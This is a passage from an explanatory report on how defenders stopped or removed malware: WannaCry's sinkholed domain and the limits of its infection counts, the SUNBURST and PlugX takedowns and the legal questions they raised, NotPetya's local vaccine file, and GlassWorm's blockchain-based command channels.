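According to Mackenzie's study, Sophos's software blocked 5.1 million attempts to install WannaCry on its customers' computers between October and December 2018. Only 40 of them involved the original file, few enough that they may have been tests. The rest involved altered copies, and there were 12,481 different files in all.

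Sophos obtained 2,725 of these files, which accounted for 97.8 percent of the detections. Somebody had disabled the check in every one. About half had the domain name removed or changed, and the others ignored the result of the connection or skipped the instructions that acted on it. Mackenzie saw signs that people had edited the finished program directly, without access to its source code, which suggests that they were not its creators. The archive was also damaged in all 2,725, and when Sophos ran samples, none encrypted any files. The most common file, with 29 percent of detections, was the one Suiche had examined on 14 May 2017.

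The broken copies can stay on a machine for years because they spread without encrypting files, whereas a working copy displays a ransom note and the owner wipes the machine. Mackenzie's figures therefore don't rule out that somebody released a working version without the check and that it died out before late 2018, but they do show that no such version had become established.

The broken copies gave some protection against the original, which skipped computers that already had WannaCry, but they were not harmless. In August 2018, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*, a new variant spread to 10,000 machines at the chipmaker TSMC and forced it to shut several factories temporarily. A worm can also do damage without encrypting anything. When Kryptos Logic tested WannaCry's attack on Windows XP, the computers crashed instead of becoming infected.

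WannaCry is still circulating. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* reports that 7.14 percent of the 71,860 customers attacked by ransomware that quarter were targets of WannaCry. That is about 5,100 people, more than for any other ransomware that Kaspersky identifies by name. *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics* gives 5.87 percent of 77,319 for the previous quarter, or about 4,500. Kaspersky's software protected all of these people, so the numbers do not directly measure how many computers are infected. They also do not separate the original worm from the broken copies, which Mackenzie's results suggest are now the great majority.

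### Keeping the domain online

The original worm would resume encrypting files if the domain stopped answering. Hutchins and Hankins therefore had to keep a web server running, despite attacks on it, for as long as infected machines remained. When a sinkhole for Conficker's domains failed, the defenders lost only some data.

The next morning, Mirai, a botnet of hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices, began flooding the domain with traffic. Its operators had a grudge against the two researchers, who had been publicly tracking them. Other floods followed over the weekend. The researchers withstood the attacks by automatically adding rented Amazon servers as traffic grew.

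Well-meaning people also endangered the sinkhole. TechCrunch reports that police seized two of its servers from a data centre in France, apparently believing that the domain was spreading WannaCry. The mistake was easy to make because infected computers everywhere were connecting to those servers, as they would to a command server. Hutchins credited Britain's National Cyber Security Centre with helping to prevent more mistakes like this.

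Two people working from their homes could not keep this up. Hankins worked about 92 hours in five days, according to his fitness tracker. Several companies offered to take over, but the researchers suspected that some wanted publicity. Hutchins also worried that giving up the domain would make it harder to identify and warn the owners of infected machines. They chose Cloudflare, which shields websites from floods of traffic and offered its services free. It took over the hosting just after midnight on 16 May.

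By July 2019 the domain had not gone down once. The month before, a routing failure that Cloudflare blamed on Verizon had cut off part of the internet for several hours. Hankins said the domain stayed reachable and that WannaCry tried to run 220,000 times during the failure. Cloudflare still received a few requests each year to take the domain down. Justin Paine, its head of trust and safety, said the company had to explain that a takedown was "the exact opposite of what you really want".

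Hankins, by then head of security at Kryptos Logic, still controlled the domain in 2019, and Cloudflare still protected it. Nobody had assigned them the task. The registries that blocked Conficker's names had at least made a joint agreement with ICANN. The WannaCry domain protected hospitals in many countries, but it depended on one small company's willingness to renew a registration and another company's willingness to provide free hosting.

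### How many infections the domain prevented

The sinkhole logged every connection, so there are plenty of numbers, but they count different things.

| Period | Count | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 15 May 2017 | about 200,000 | contacts with the sinkhole | Kaspersky |
| First two weeks | 727,000 | IP addresses of likely victims | Kryptos Logic |
| First two weeks | 14 to 16 million | estimated infections and reinfections stopped | Kryptos Logic |
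| May to December 2017 | about 900 million | contacts with the sinkhole | Kryptos Logic |
| June 2019 | about 60 million | times the worm started and exited | TechCrunch |

The first problem with the infection count was that news sites linked to the domain and thousands of curious people clicked. MalwareTech (2017) warned in *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* that this had made the public counter too high, and gave a corrected total of 416,989 connections from programs other than web browsers by the morning of 19 May. That total is hard to reconcile with TechCrunch's report of about a million prevented infections in the first two days. It fits the other figures better if it counted each IP address once.

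IP addresses were a poor guide to the number of infected computers, as with Conficker, partly because a whole company can share one. Kryptos Logic instead estimated the number from contacts with the domain. It excluded contacts from web browsers and from periods when it knew attackers were flooding the servers, and assumed that an infected computer restarted one to three times a day. The worm contacts the domain only when it starts, so an address with thousands of contacts a day had to have many infected machines behind it, or a few that the worm kept breaking into.

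This produced the estimate of 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections, an average of about 20 per address. The company thought 2 to 3 million separate computers were involved. It acknowledged that changing addresses, time zones and floods of traffic it had failed to filter out could have skewed the result.

Reinfections can make the number of contacts much larger than the number of computers protected. Suppose an office has 40 unpatched computers that can reach the domain and one infected computer that cannot, perhaps because of a firewall rule. Every morning somebody switches on the infected computer, and the worm breaks into the other 40. Each new copy contacts the domain and exits, leaving nothing behind to prevent another break-in the next day. After 30 days the sinkhole has logged 1,200 contacts, but the domain has saved the files on 40 computers at most. The 900 million contacts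 logged by December 2017 may have accumulated in much the same way. A single American cloud provider produced 6 million of them in two days that July. Kryptos Logic itself said that the contacts did not measure the number of systems protected.

The later figures may also count infections that the domain did not prevent, because some of the altered copies Mackenzie examined still connected to the original domain but ignored the answer. The sinkhole would log such a copy as a prevented infection. Mackenzie cites Hankins's figure of 60 million for June 2019 as evidence that the original worm was still widespread, yet Sophos had seen the original file only 40 times in three months. Sophos's customers are probably better protected than the neglected networks that contact the sinkhole, which may explain much of the difference. Altered copies could explain some of the rest.

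The counts could also be too low, because they leave out the computers that each victim would have gone on to infect. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Newswise that the high early counts referred to machines that had tried to reach the domain. The malware had shut itself down on those that succeeded, so the domain had saved many of the computers that the press was reporting as victims.

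Kryptos Logic also estimated that without the domain WannaCry could easily have cost tens of billions of dollars. It based this partly on losses that large companies had reported from NotPetya, and partly on its own logs, which recorded over 1,000 contacts from each of at least 250 organisations worth more than a billion dollars. This is the least reliable of its estimates. It assumes those organisations would have left their networks running as the damage spread, but many would have disconnected machines or hurried to patch them. The company was also selling security services and assessing its own achievement. A more cautious conclusion is that the domain spared at least hundreds of thousands of computers in the first weeks, and probably millions.

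### The attribution to North Korea

The first public clue to who wrote WannaCry came within days, when security researcher Neel Mehta noticed that a version from February 2017 shared a function with Contopee, a program linked to the Lazarus group. Investigators had connected this group to North Korea and blamed it for the 2014 attack on Sony and the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank.

Programmers often copy code, so a shared function may mean little. This one was unusual because it disguised the malware's traffic as an ordinary encrypted web connection and made peculiar errors in doing so, such as writing a message's length with the bytes in the wrong order. Kryptos Logic thought WannaCry's authors either had access to Lazarus's code or had studied the trick and imitated it, which would not have been very hard.

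Governments had other intelligence, and their statements became more definite over the year. In June 2017 the NSA expressed moderate confidence that North Korea was responsible. In late October Ben Wallace, a British security minister, told the BBC that the government was "as sure as possible". The United States and Britain formally accused North Korea in December, seven months after the attack. North Korea denied involvement. On 6 September 2018 the US Department of Justice announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over WannaCry, the Sony attack and the Bangladesh theft.

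The accusations gave governments a basis for sanctions and criminal charges, but American police could not arrest Park, who was believed to be in North Korea. The accusations also did not change the defence against the worm. Hutchins had registered the domain on the first day, when nobody knew who had written the worm, and Kryptos Logic had to keep it online whoever the author was. Deterring North Korea would not have stopped the altered copies, which other people had apparently made.

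## SUNBURST and PlugX: stop signals sent on purpose

Hutchins found WannaCry's off switch by accident. In two later cases, defenders read the malware's code, found a signal that would make it stop or delete itself, and deliberately sent that signal. In December 2020, three American companies did this to SUNBURST, a spying program hidden in business software. In 2024, French and American authorities did it to PlugX, a spying program that was still spreading on USB drives after its operators had lost control of it.

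### How SUNBURST took orders

SolarWinds, a software company in Texas, makes Orion, which large organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 intruders hid a backdoor called SUNBURST, a secret means of remote control, in Orion's updates. SolarWinds signed the updates without noticing and sent them to nearly 18,000 customers. SUNBURST arrived with these updates and, unlike a worm, did not copy itself. The first public analysis, FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), appeared on 13 December. FireEye did not know who the attackers were and labelled them UNC2452.

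Once installed, SUNBURST did nothing for about two weeks. It then began looking up domain names that ended in avsvmcloud.com. The rest of each name encoded an identifier for the computer and, at first, the name of the organisation's internal network. The attackers ran the name server for avsvmcloud.com, so the lookup alone showed them who the victim was. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) explains how the attackers used the reply.

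SUNBURST did not connect to the IP address that came back. It compared the address with a list of ranges in its code, and each range stood for an order. These are some of them:

| Address in the reply | What SUNBURST did |
|---|---|
| Starts with 18.130 or 99.79 | Became active and waited for the name of a command server |
| Starts with 41.84.159 | Stopped being active and went back to waiting |
| Starts with 10, 192.168, 20.140 or 20.141 | Shut down permanently |

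If the attackers wanted to break into a particular ministry, their server answered the ministry's next lookup with an address starting with 18.130. The last digits of the address contained settings, such as how long to wait between contacts. The next reply gave another domain name, and SUNBURST connected to that domain for detailed commands, such as copying a file or starting a program.

SUNBURST shut itself down by changing a setting in one of Orion's configuration files to 3. It checked this setting whenever it started, and if the value was 3, it did nothing further. An infected computer therefore needed to receive the right answer only once, whereas WannaCry had to reach its domain every time it started.

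Eckels and colleagues suggest that the attackers used the shutdown to drop victims who did not interest them or whose files they had already taken. Some of the ranges also look like a precaution against researchers, since sandboxes often return addresses starting with 10 or 192.168, which are reserved for private networks. The range that includes 20.140 and 20.141 belongs to Microsoft. If the sandbox theory of WannaCry is right, the attackers behind WannaCry and SUNBURST both gave defenders a kill switch while trying to avoid analysis.

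### The switch of December 2020

FireEye found the shutdown ranges in the code, but it needed help to send the signal. GoDaddy was the registrar for avsvmcloud.com, and Microsoft controlled an address in one of the ranges. According to Security Affairs' *FireEye, GoDaddy, and Microsoft created a kill switch for SolarWinds backdoor*, GoDaddy set up a wildcard record, which made every name under the domain resolve to 20.140.0.1. One record was enough because SUNBURST generated a different name for each computer but put them all under the same domain, whereas Conficker used separate domains that defenders had to block individually.

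The domain was returning Microsoft's address by 15 December 2020, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. FireEye confirmed the operation the next day in a statement to KrebsOnSecurity (2020), which had seen signs that Microsoft took control of the domain a little earlier. SUNBURST waited up to nine hours between lookups, so a copy that was running and online should have received the stop signal within a day.

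On 5 January 2021, three weeks after the kill switch was activated, CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021) described the attackers as "likely Russian in origin". On 15 April, the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) named Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and reported that US intelligence agencies had high confidence in this. That day, the government expelled ten Russian diplomatic staff and sanctioned six Russian technology companies for supporting the intelligence services' hacking. The government had to identify a culprit to take these measures, but the three companies had needed only the code, the domain and an address in the right range to activate the kill switch.

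### Intruders who had other ways in

FireEye warned that the kill switch would not remove the attackers from networks where they had set up other backdoors. It said they had done this quickly in the intrusions it had seen. SUNBURST gave the attackers their first access and let them choose among thousands of victims. In the networks they chose, they used it to install another tool, typically a customised version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing network security.

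Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) reports that the attackers "went out of their way" to keep SUNBURST and Cobalt Strike separate, so that anyone who discovered one would be less likely to find the other. The separation also let Cobalt Strike keep running after SUNBURST had shut down. CISA warned in its alert that the infection would probably continue where the attackers had already moved to another command server.

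The attackers could also get in without malware. On some networks they stole the certificate that signs login tokens, which let users open email and other online services without entering a password each time. With it, they could issue themselves valid tokens and read the email of people they chose. They also added their own credentials to applications in Microsoft's cloud. None of this involved looking up avsvmcloud.com, so no answer from that domain could stop it. CISA found that in some cases they had first got in by guessing passwords, and it was investigating break-ins at organisations that did not use Orion.

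The switch therefore gave the least protection to the attackers' main targets. By 5 January, investigators had found further intrusions at fewer than ten US government agencies and believed that only a small share of the 18,000 customers had suffered any. The switch kept the attackers from using SUNBURST to return to the other customers. CISA told organisations with signs of further intrusion to assume their whole network was compromised, and warned that they might have to rebuild it.

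A shutdown of SUNBURST did not prove that a network was clean either, because the attackers could have sent the shutdown order themselves after getting in another way. If a computer had stopped contacting the domain before 14 December and its owner had done nothing to stop it, CISA told the owner to assume that the attackers had broken in further.

### PlugX and a seven-dollar address

PlugX is much older than SUNBURST. Front companies linked to China's Ministry of State Security developed it in 2008, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. In 2020 the hacking group Mustang Panda added the ability to spread by USB drive, which let PlugX reach computers not connected to the internet.

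*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), a conference talk by two researchers at the French security company Sekoia, describes how PlugX spreads through USB drives. PlugX moves the files on a drive into a hidden folder and leaves a shortcut in their place. Opening the shortcut runs PlugX, which then displays the hidden folder, so the user sees the expected files. Meanwhile, PlugX copies itself to the computer, sets itself to start with Windows, and infects other USB drives plugged in later. It also copies certain documents to a hidden place on the drive, so the drive can carry them out of an offline computer.

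This version contacted a fixed IP address instead of a domain name, so no registry could block it. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, a Sophos report, Szappanos had connected the address to outbreaks in countries as far apart as Papua New Guinea and Ghana. On 21 September 2023, Aimé and Meslay checked the address and got no reply. They acquired it for $7 and were soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second.

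Over the next six months, more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries contacted the sinkhole, but only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on any one day. As with Conficker, the total is inflated because infected machines change addresses, so the daily figure is probably closer to the number of infected machines. Aimé and Meslay called the network "essentially a small botnet".

PlugX encrypted its communications, but every copy of the program contained part of the key and the server supplied the rest. PlugX also lacked the digital signature check that had kept outsiders from commanding Conficker. Anyone with a copy of PlugX and control of the address could therefore send it orders.

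### Turla and the expired Andromeda domains

Somebody with worse intentions could have bought the address. In January 2023, the security company Mandiant described a similar takeover involving Andromeda, a program that criminals had spread widely in the 2010s. Police arrested its alleged mastermind, a Belarusian, in 2017, but copies survived on computers and USB drives. According to Computer Weekly, Andromeda turned up in 2021 on refurbished laptops that a British government scheme had given to vulnerable children.

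In December 2021 somebody plugged an infected USB drive into a computer in Ukraine. CyberScoop reports that the drive carried a 2013 version of Andromeda. The criminals behind Andromeda had let some of their command domains expire, and from about January 2022 Turla, a spying group widely linked to Russia, re-registered at least three of them. Turla could then see which infected computers made contact and choose among them. In August and September 2022, according to MITRE's *C0026* (2023), it sent two spying programs to selected Andromeda victims. It also copied files out of a victim's system.

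Computer Weekly suggests that Turla also handed out infected drives, but MITRE describes the targets as people whose computers already had Andromeda. If MITRE is right, criminals had infected them years before, and Turla bought only a few domain names. Mandiant only suspected that the buyer was Turla, though the tools and methods matched the group's earlier operations. The victims were in the same danger whoever bought the domains. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant warned that other attackers could use expired domains in the same way.

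The arrest in 2017 had not prevented this, because it left the infections and the domains in place. PlugX's operators had also stopped using their address, and anyone who owned it or could intercept traffic to it could reuse the infected machines. Aimé and Meslay knew of four command addresses for the worm and controlled one. Another appeared to be running a tool that analysts use to imitate internet services, so a different researcher may have controlled it. The pair did not know what had happened to the other two.

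### Two ways to remove PlugX

Sekoia held the address, so nobody else could send commands to the worm, but it was still copying itself to USB drives. Aimé and Meslay worked out two ways to remove it.

The simpler method used a deletion command built into PlugX. The sinkhole could send it in a single reply that worked for every infected computer. PlugX then deleted the files it had created and the Windows settings that made it start automatically. Windows does not normally let a program delete itself while it is running, so PlugX wrote a short script and exited. The script deleted the program, its folder, and finally itself. The command did not clean infected USB drives.

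The other method used six replies to transfer a new program to the computer and run it. This program removed PlugX from the computer and from any infected drive plugged in at the time. It also moved the user's files out of the hidden folder and deleted the documents PlugX had collected. The researchers called this "very intrusive" because it rearranged files on somebody else's drive. The deleted documents might also have been useful evidence of what the spies wanted.

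Sekoia could have sent the deletion command to every machine that contacted it. According to The Record, the company worried about the legal consequences of a mass removal, which only police agencies such as the FBI had attempted before. Sekoia left the decision to each country's police, cybersecurity authority or computer emergency response team, an approach it called "sovereign disinfection".

Under Sekoia's plan, the authorities would list the networks they wanted cleaned. The list was necessary because an IP address can give the wrong location when a computer connects to the internet through another country, for example by satellite. Sekoia would give the authorities access to the removal system for three months, during which the sinkhole would answer every PlugX request from the listed networks with a removal command or program.

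### The French and American operations

The Paris prosecutor's office and the cyber unit of the French gendarmerie supervised the international campaign. In a week, Sekoia built a website where participating governments could see their infections and choose networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for lists of infected addresses and 22 expressed interest in removal, but only ten went ahead, mostly with the simpler deletion command.

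The sinkhole sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 IP addresses, or almost 11 per address. The number of cleaned computers could be well below 59,475, because a computer needed cleaning again each time someone plugged the infected drive back in.

In the United States, the FBI worked with the French police, using the remote-search power created by the 2016 change to Rule 41. It obtained the first of nine successive warrants on 28 August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the FBI's request for the last warrant, describes the procedure. When an infected computer contacted the server, the server requested its IP address and, if the address was American, sent the deletion command. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions.

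The affidavit identified Mustang Panda as the user of this version and stated that the Chinese government paid the group. Rule 41 did not require either statement, and the warrant defined the computers it covered by the malware on them and the address they contacted. The FBI could therefore have made the same request without knowing who used the malware.

The U.S. Department of Justice's January 2025 announcement, *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, reported that the operation cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. Because a computer's address can change, some machines were probably counted more than once, and the FBI may have cleaned more than a tenth of them. But in December 2024, after almost four months of sending the command, the FBI told the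 court that numerous American computers were still infected. It is unclear whether the ten countries in the French count included the United States, so the two totals may overlap.

### Changing a stranger's computer

In the Coreflood case the FBI had asked owners for written consent before removing anything, but with PlugX it asked a judge instead and notified owners afterwards through their internet providers. The FBI argued in its affidavit that earlier notice could lead to publicity and give the hackers a chance to change the malware. That argument was not very convincing by then, because Sekoia had publicly described its takeover of the address and the deletion command in April 2024, four months before the first warrant, and Mustang Panda no longer controlled the server.

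A better reason for not asking owners first is that most did not know their computers were infected, and the FBI had only their IP addresses. Asking for consent had worked with organisations in the Coreflood case, but many of the American computers infected with PlugX were in private homes.

In the comments on Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025), one reader objected that only an emergency with no other reasonable solution could justify such an intrusion, and that malware active for years was not an emergency. The emergency standard is sensible, but an old infection can still do harm, as Andromeda did to victims in Ukraine after about eight years. The long delay better supports the argument that the authorities had time to try something less intrusive.

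One option was to warn people and let them clean their own machines. Senki's *PlugX Infections* explains that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that reports infections to network owners, was already doing this with Sekoia's data. Warnings respect the owner's choice, but Asghari and colleagues had found little sign that national programmes based on them sped up the removal of Conficker. Internet providers could also have disconnected infected customers. In reply to a similar suggestion, another reader on Schneier on Security said that disconnection would cut off every device in the house and leave the computer infected, able to contact the server from the next network it joined.

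The risk of damage is harder to judge. Sekoia and the FBI had both closely studied the deletion command, which was part of PlugX, but tests on a limited number of machines cannot cover every combination of hardware and software among thousands. If the command did break something, an owner who had never heard of PlugX would have had little reason to suspect its removal, at least until the notice arrived. A lack of complaints would therefore be weak evidence that the command had harmed nobody.

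The law may also treat the two removal methods differently. Zeitlin's argument that deleting malware is not a seizure fits PlugX's own deletion command fairly well, but it does not cover a new program that moves the owner's documents on a USB drive. Zeitlin's argument about searches excludes commands that return information to the police. The FBI's server requested each computer's IP address before removing anything, so even by that argument the FBI had reason to get a warrant.

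The SUNBURST switch also changed other people's computers, because it altered a setting in Orion on every machine that received the answer. FireEye described it as a collaboration between companies and mentioned no court order. A reader of KrebsOnSecurity found it "quite scary" that companies could take over a domain without one. The change was small, and stopping an active spying operation was more urgent than cleaning up a four-year-old worm. Still, an error in reading SUNBURST's code would have affected government networks around the world, and no judge had asked how the companies tested the switch.

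Neither removal method could reach a USB drive that was not plugged in or a computer that never went online. Aimé and Meslay considered the worm "nearly unstoppable" for this reason. This weakens the case for removal, because an owner may bear the risk of the command and then have the computer reinfected by a drive that was missed. The defenders could use the server to remove PlugX again only if they still held the address and had permission to send the command. In the United States, that permission ended on 3 January 2025.

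## NotPetya and GlassWorm: malware with no domain to take over

SUNBURST and PlugX each contacted an address that defenders could take over. NotPetya, which broke out in June 2017, did its damage without contacting any outside server. GlassWorm, a worm that appeared in October 2025, found its command servers through a public blockchain, where no registry can withdraw a record.

### How NotPetya spread

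NotPetya began spreading on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry. Its authors had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a tax and accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses use, and sent the malware out through the program's updates. NotPetya encrypted each infected computer and displayed a demand for payment in Bitcoin.

NotPetya attacked other computers in an office from the first infected one, using EternalBlue, the stolen code that WannaCry had used. It also copied passwords from the infected computer's memory, used them to log in to other machines, and started itself there with ordinary Windows administration tools. The patch against EternalBlue did not stop this second method. If an administrator had recently logged in to an infected machine, that person's password might give NotPetya access to every computer in the company. None of these steps needed an outside server, so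 defenders had no domain to register.

Wired magazine reported that NotPetya brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. On the first day, Microsoft saw it on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine, and in 64 other countries. Many of the foreign victims were companies with an office in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser during the attack, later confirmed to Wired an estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage.

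### A vaccine for one computer at a time

Amit Serper of the security company Cybereason found a way to stop NotPetya on the day of the outbreak. When the program started, it looked in the C:\Windows folder for a file with its own name and exited if it found one. The check was probably meant to keep it from running twice on the same machine. Users could protect a computer by creating a file named perfc, with no extension, in that folder, as Cybereason (2017) announced.

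The announcement called this a kill switch, although SC Media reports that Serper preferred to call it a vaccination. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, dismissed the kill switch claims as "nothing more than PR", because a real kill switch would have to work remotely.

His objection is about more than the name. WannaCry's domain had protected people who were asleep or had never heard of the worm. Each copy of NotPetya looked for the vaccine file on the computer it was on, and only someone with access to that computer could put the file there. A company could use its management software to create the file on thousands of machines at once, but its staff had to know about it before the malware arrived. Wordfence (2017), a security company, reported the discovery at 3:19 p.m. Pacific time, which was after midnight in Ukraine and too late for most of the companies that NotPetya had hit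 during the working day.

The local file worked even on computers that could not reach the internet, including those behind the kind of proxy that had made WannaCry's domain useless. Nobody had to keep a server running or defend it against floods of traffic. The file also blocked NotPetya on patched machines, which the malware could still infect using stolen passwords. But Cybereason expected it to work only against the original malware. NotPetya checked for a file with its own name, so a copy released under a different name would presumably have run even where perfc was present.

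NotPetya's authors relied on two services that other people controlled. One was an email inbox at the German provider Posteo, which victims had to contact after paying. Posteo closed it on the first day. This didn't slow the spread, and Wordfence warned that victims could no longer reach the author to recover their files. Victims probably lost little from the closure. Kaspersky found the next day that the code NotPetya showed each victim was random, so nobody could have used it to work out the decryption key. The other service was M.E.Doc's update system. Ukrainian police prevented another malicious update by seizing the company's servers on 4 July, but NotPetya had spread a week earlier.

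### A worm in code editors

GlassWorm infected programmers' computers through extensions, which are small add-ons for code editors. Microsoft runs a marketplace of extensions for its editor, Visual Studio Code. The Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit, runs another called Open VSX, which serves related editors such as Cursor and Windsurf.

According to Koi Security, the company that discovered GlassWorm, the attackers used a programmer's stolen account to publish a new version of a legitimate extension. They wrote the malicious part in characters that editors display as blank space, so a person reading the code would not see it. Once installed, the malware collected passwords and access tokens, which are strings of characters that let software log in to a service without a password. The attackers used some of these tokens to publish infected versions of other extensions and packages. GlassWorm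 also stole from cryptocurrency wallets and gave the attackers remote control of the computer.

In its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), the Eclipse Foundation disputed that GlassWorm was a worm. The foundation said the stolen credentials could extend the attackers' reach, but the malware did not spread by itself. Koi Security called the spread automatic. Stolen accounts clearly led to further infections, but it is less clear how much of the spreading people did by hand. The foundation also thought the reported 35,800 downloads overstated the number of victims, because bots had inflated the count.

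### Orders on a blockchain

A blockchain is a record of transactions, and many independent computers each keep a copy. The computers add transactions in blocks, and each block includes a hash of the one before it. Altering an old entry would change every later hash, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. No company or registry can delete an entry as a result, even if everyone agrees that it is being used for a crime.

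GlassWorm used the Solana blockchain, which lets people attach a short note, or memo, to a transaction. The operators wrote their command server's address in these notes. Each infected computer stored the identifier of a particular wallet, or blockchain account. It requested that wallet's recent transactions from a public Solana server, read the note and connected to the address in it.

Defenders can still have the command server shut down, or its domain suspended if it has one. But the operators can rent another server and post its address for a fraction of a cent, as Koi Security (2025) points out, and every infected machine will find it. They choose the next address only when they need it, so defenders can't block a list of addresses in advance the way they could block Conficker's domains.

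The record is public, however, so defenders can read each new address as soon as the malware can. They can also look for computers that contact Solana but have no reason to. A company that does no business with cryptocurrency can block access to Solana's public servers from its own network, but those servers have too many legitimate users for anyone to shut them down.

CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* lists three other channels that GlassWorm had by 2026. One used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users' computers store small pieces of data for one another.

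| Channel | What infected machines found there | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Solana blockchain | address of a command server | nobody |
| BitTorrent network | settings, stored under the operators' keys | no central operator |
| Google Calendar | location on a command server, in an event's title | Google |
| Rented servers | the malicious programs themselves | the hosting companies |

Conficker C's author had to build a peer-to-peer network, but GlassWorm's operators used existing public networks that many other people relied on.

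### What the marketplaces could do

The Eclipse Foundation had no control over the blockchain, but it controlled Open VSX, where many programmers had downloaded the malware. It removed the known malicious extensions and cancelled the stolen tokens used to publish them. Microsoft removed an infected extension from its own marketplace after an alert from Koi Security. Neither organization needed to know who the attackers were. On 21 October 2025 the foundation declared the incident closed and promised shorter-lived tokens and automatic scans of new extensions.

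Sixteen days later, Koi Security found three more infected extensions on Open VSX, with about 10,000 downloads between them. The command servers it had named in October were still running. The operators had posted a new note on Solana, but it pointed to the same servers. So far, the blockchain's resistance to takedowns had hardly mattered, because nobody had shut down the ordinary servers that the notes pointed to.

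The operators also adapted to the marketplaces' checks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that by March 2026 they were publishing harmless extensions and later updating them to install a second, malicious one automatically. The security company Socket had found at least 72 more malicious extensions on Open VSX since the end of January. In April it found another 73 that copied legitimate products. Only six of these were confirmed as malicious, and the rest appeared to be waiting for an update (The Hacker News, 2026). A scan at publication finds nothing malicious in such an extension, so a marketplace also has to check every later version.

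### The takedown of May 2026

On 26 May 2026 the security company CrowdStrike cut off all four channels at once, with help from Google and the Shadowserver Foundation. The timing mattered because the operators could have used any surviving channel to send the machines a new address.

CrowdStrike has not fully explained how it dealt with the two channels that nobody controls. It described a "takeover" of several Solana wallets. iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* asks whether this meant capturing the wallets' secret keys, but gives no details. The old notes must still be on the blockchain, but anyone with the keys could add a newer one, and infected machines would follow it. That would fit CrowdStrike's statement that all infected machines now contact an address it runs, but it is only a guess.

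For BitTorrent, iTnews concluded that CrowdStrike had probably used an eclipse attack. In this attack, defenders surround the place where the network stores a piece of data with their own computers, so anyone looking for the data reaches only them. The FBI's partners had isolated Gameover Zeus's machines in a similar way. A network without an owner can still have weaknesses, but defenders have to find a new weakness in each design.

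The takedown did not clean any computers or make stolen passwords safe again. CrowdStrike published its address so that companies could search their records for machines that had contacted it. CrowdStrike also argued that defenders could act without waiting for "years of judicial process", and its account mentions no court order.

CrowdStrike could say only that the operators were probably in Russia. Like Conficker A, GlassWorm spared computers in its authors' presumed home region, in this case much of the former Soviet Union. The previous autumn, Koi Security had found an opening in one of the attackers' servers and given the police the attackers' account names at cryptocurrency exchanges. The takedown did not depend on any of this information. In CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike disrupts Glassworm botnet that preyed on open-source supply chain*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said disruption was among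 the best tools available when arrests were impossible. He expected it to raise the attackers' costs but acknowledged that it might not eliminate the attackers.

Two weeks later, somebody uploaded two more malicious extensions to Open VSX. Edwards (2026), in *GlassWASM*, attributes them to GlassWorm's developer with medium confidence, because they read Solana notes in the same unusual format. The extensions used a wallet whose first note was dated 23 May, three days before the takedown. If the attribution is right, the developer already had a replacement channel that CrowdStrike had missed. The note led to an ordinary domain, dodod.lat, but the server there was supplying no programs when Edwards checked, so the purpose of the attack remained unknown.

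Open VSX quickly removed both extensions, which had copied the names of two legitimate extensions and their publishers. Microsoft's marketplace would have prevented this copying because it ties each publisher's name to a verified owner. That check does not stop every attack. In October 2026, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) described two more extensions linked to GlassWorm, with thousands of installations across both marketplaces.

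### Shai-Hulud and the npm registry

The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared in September 2025, spread through npm, a registry from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code. GitHub, a Microsoft company, runs npm. (Package registries are unrelated to domain name registries.) When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for tokens that allowed publishing to npm. It then published infected versions of the packages that the programmer maintained.

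Every new infection therefore had to pass through GitHub's registry. GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. It didn't need to know who had written Shai-Hulud, or which publishers were victims and which, if any, were attackers. Conficker's defenders could not have done anything similar, because that worm travelled directly from one computer to another.

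Removing a package from npm does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes companies that had published infected packages and also used them internally, so rebuilding a computer from their own software could infect it again. The security company Sygnia, which handled these cases, advised companies to rebuild from trusted sources. Companies also have to replace the stolen credentials, because the worm uses them to reach new systems.

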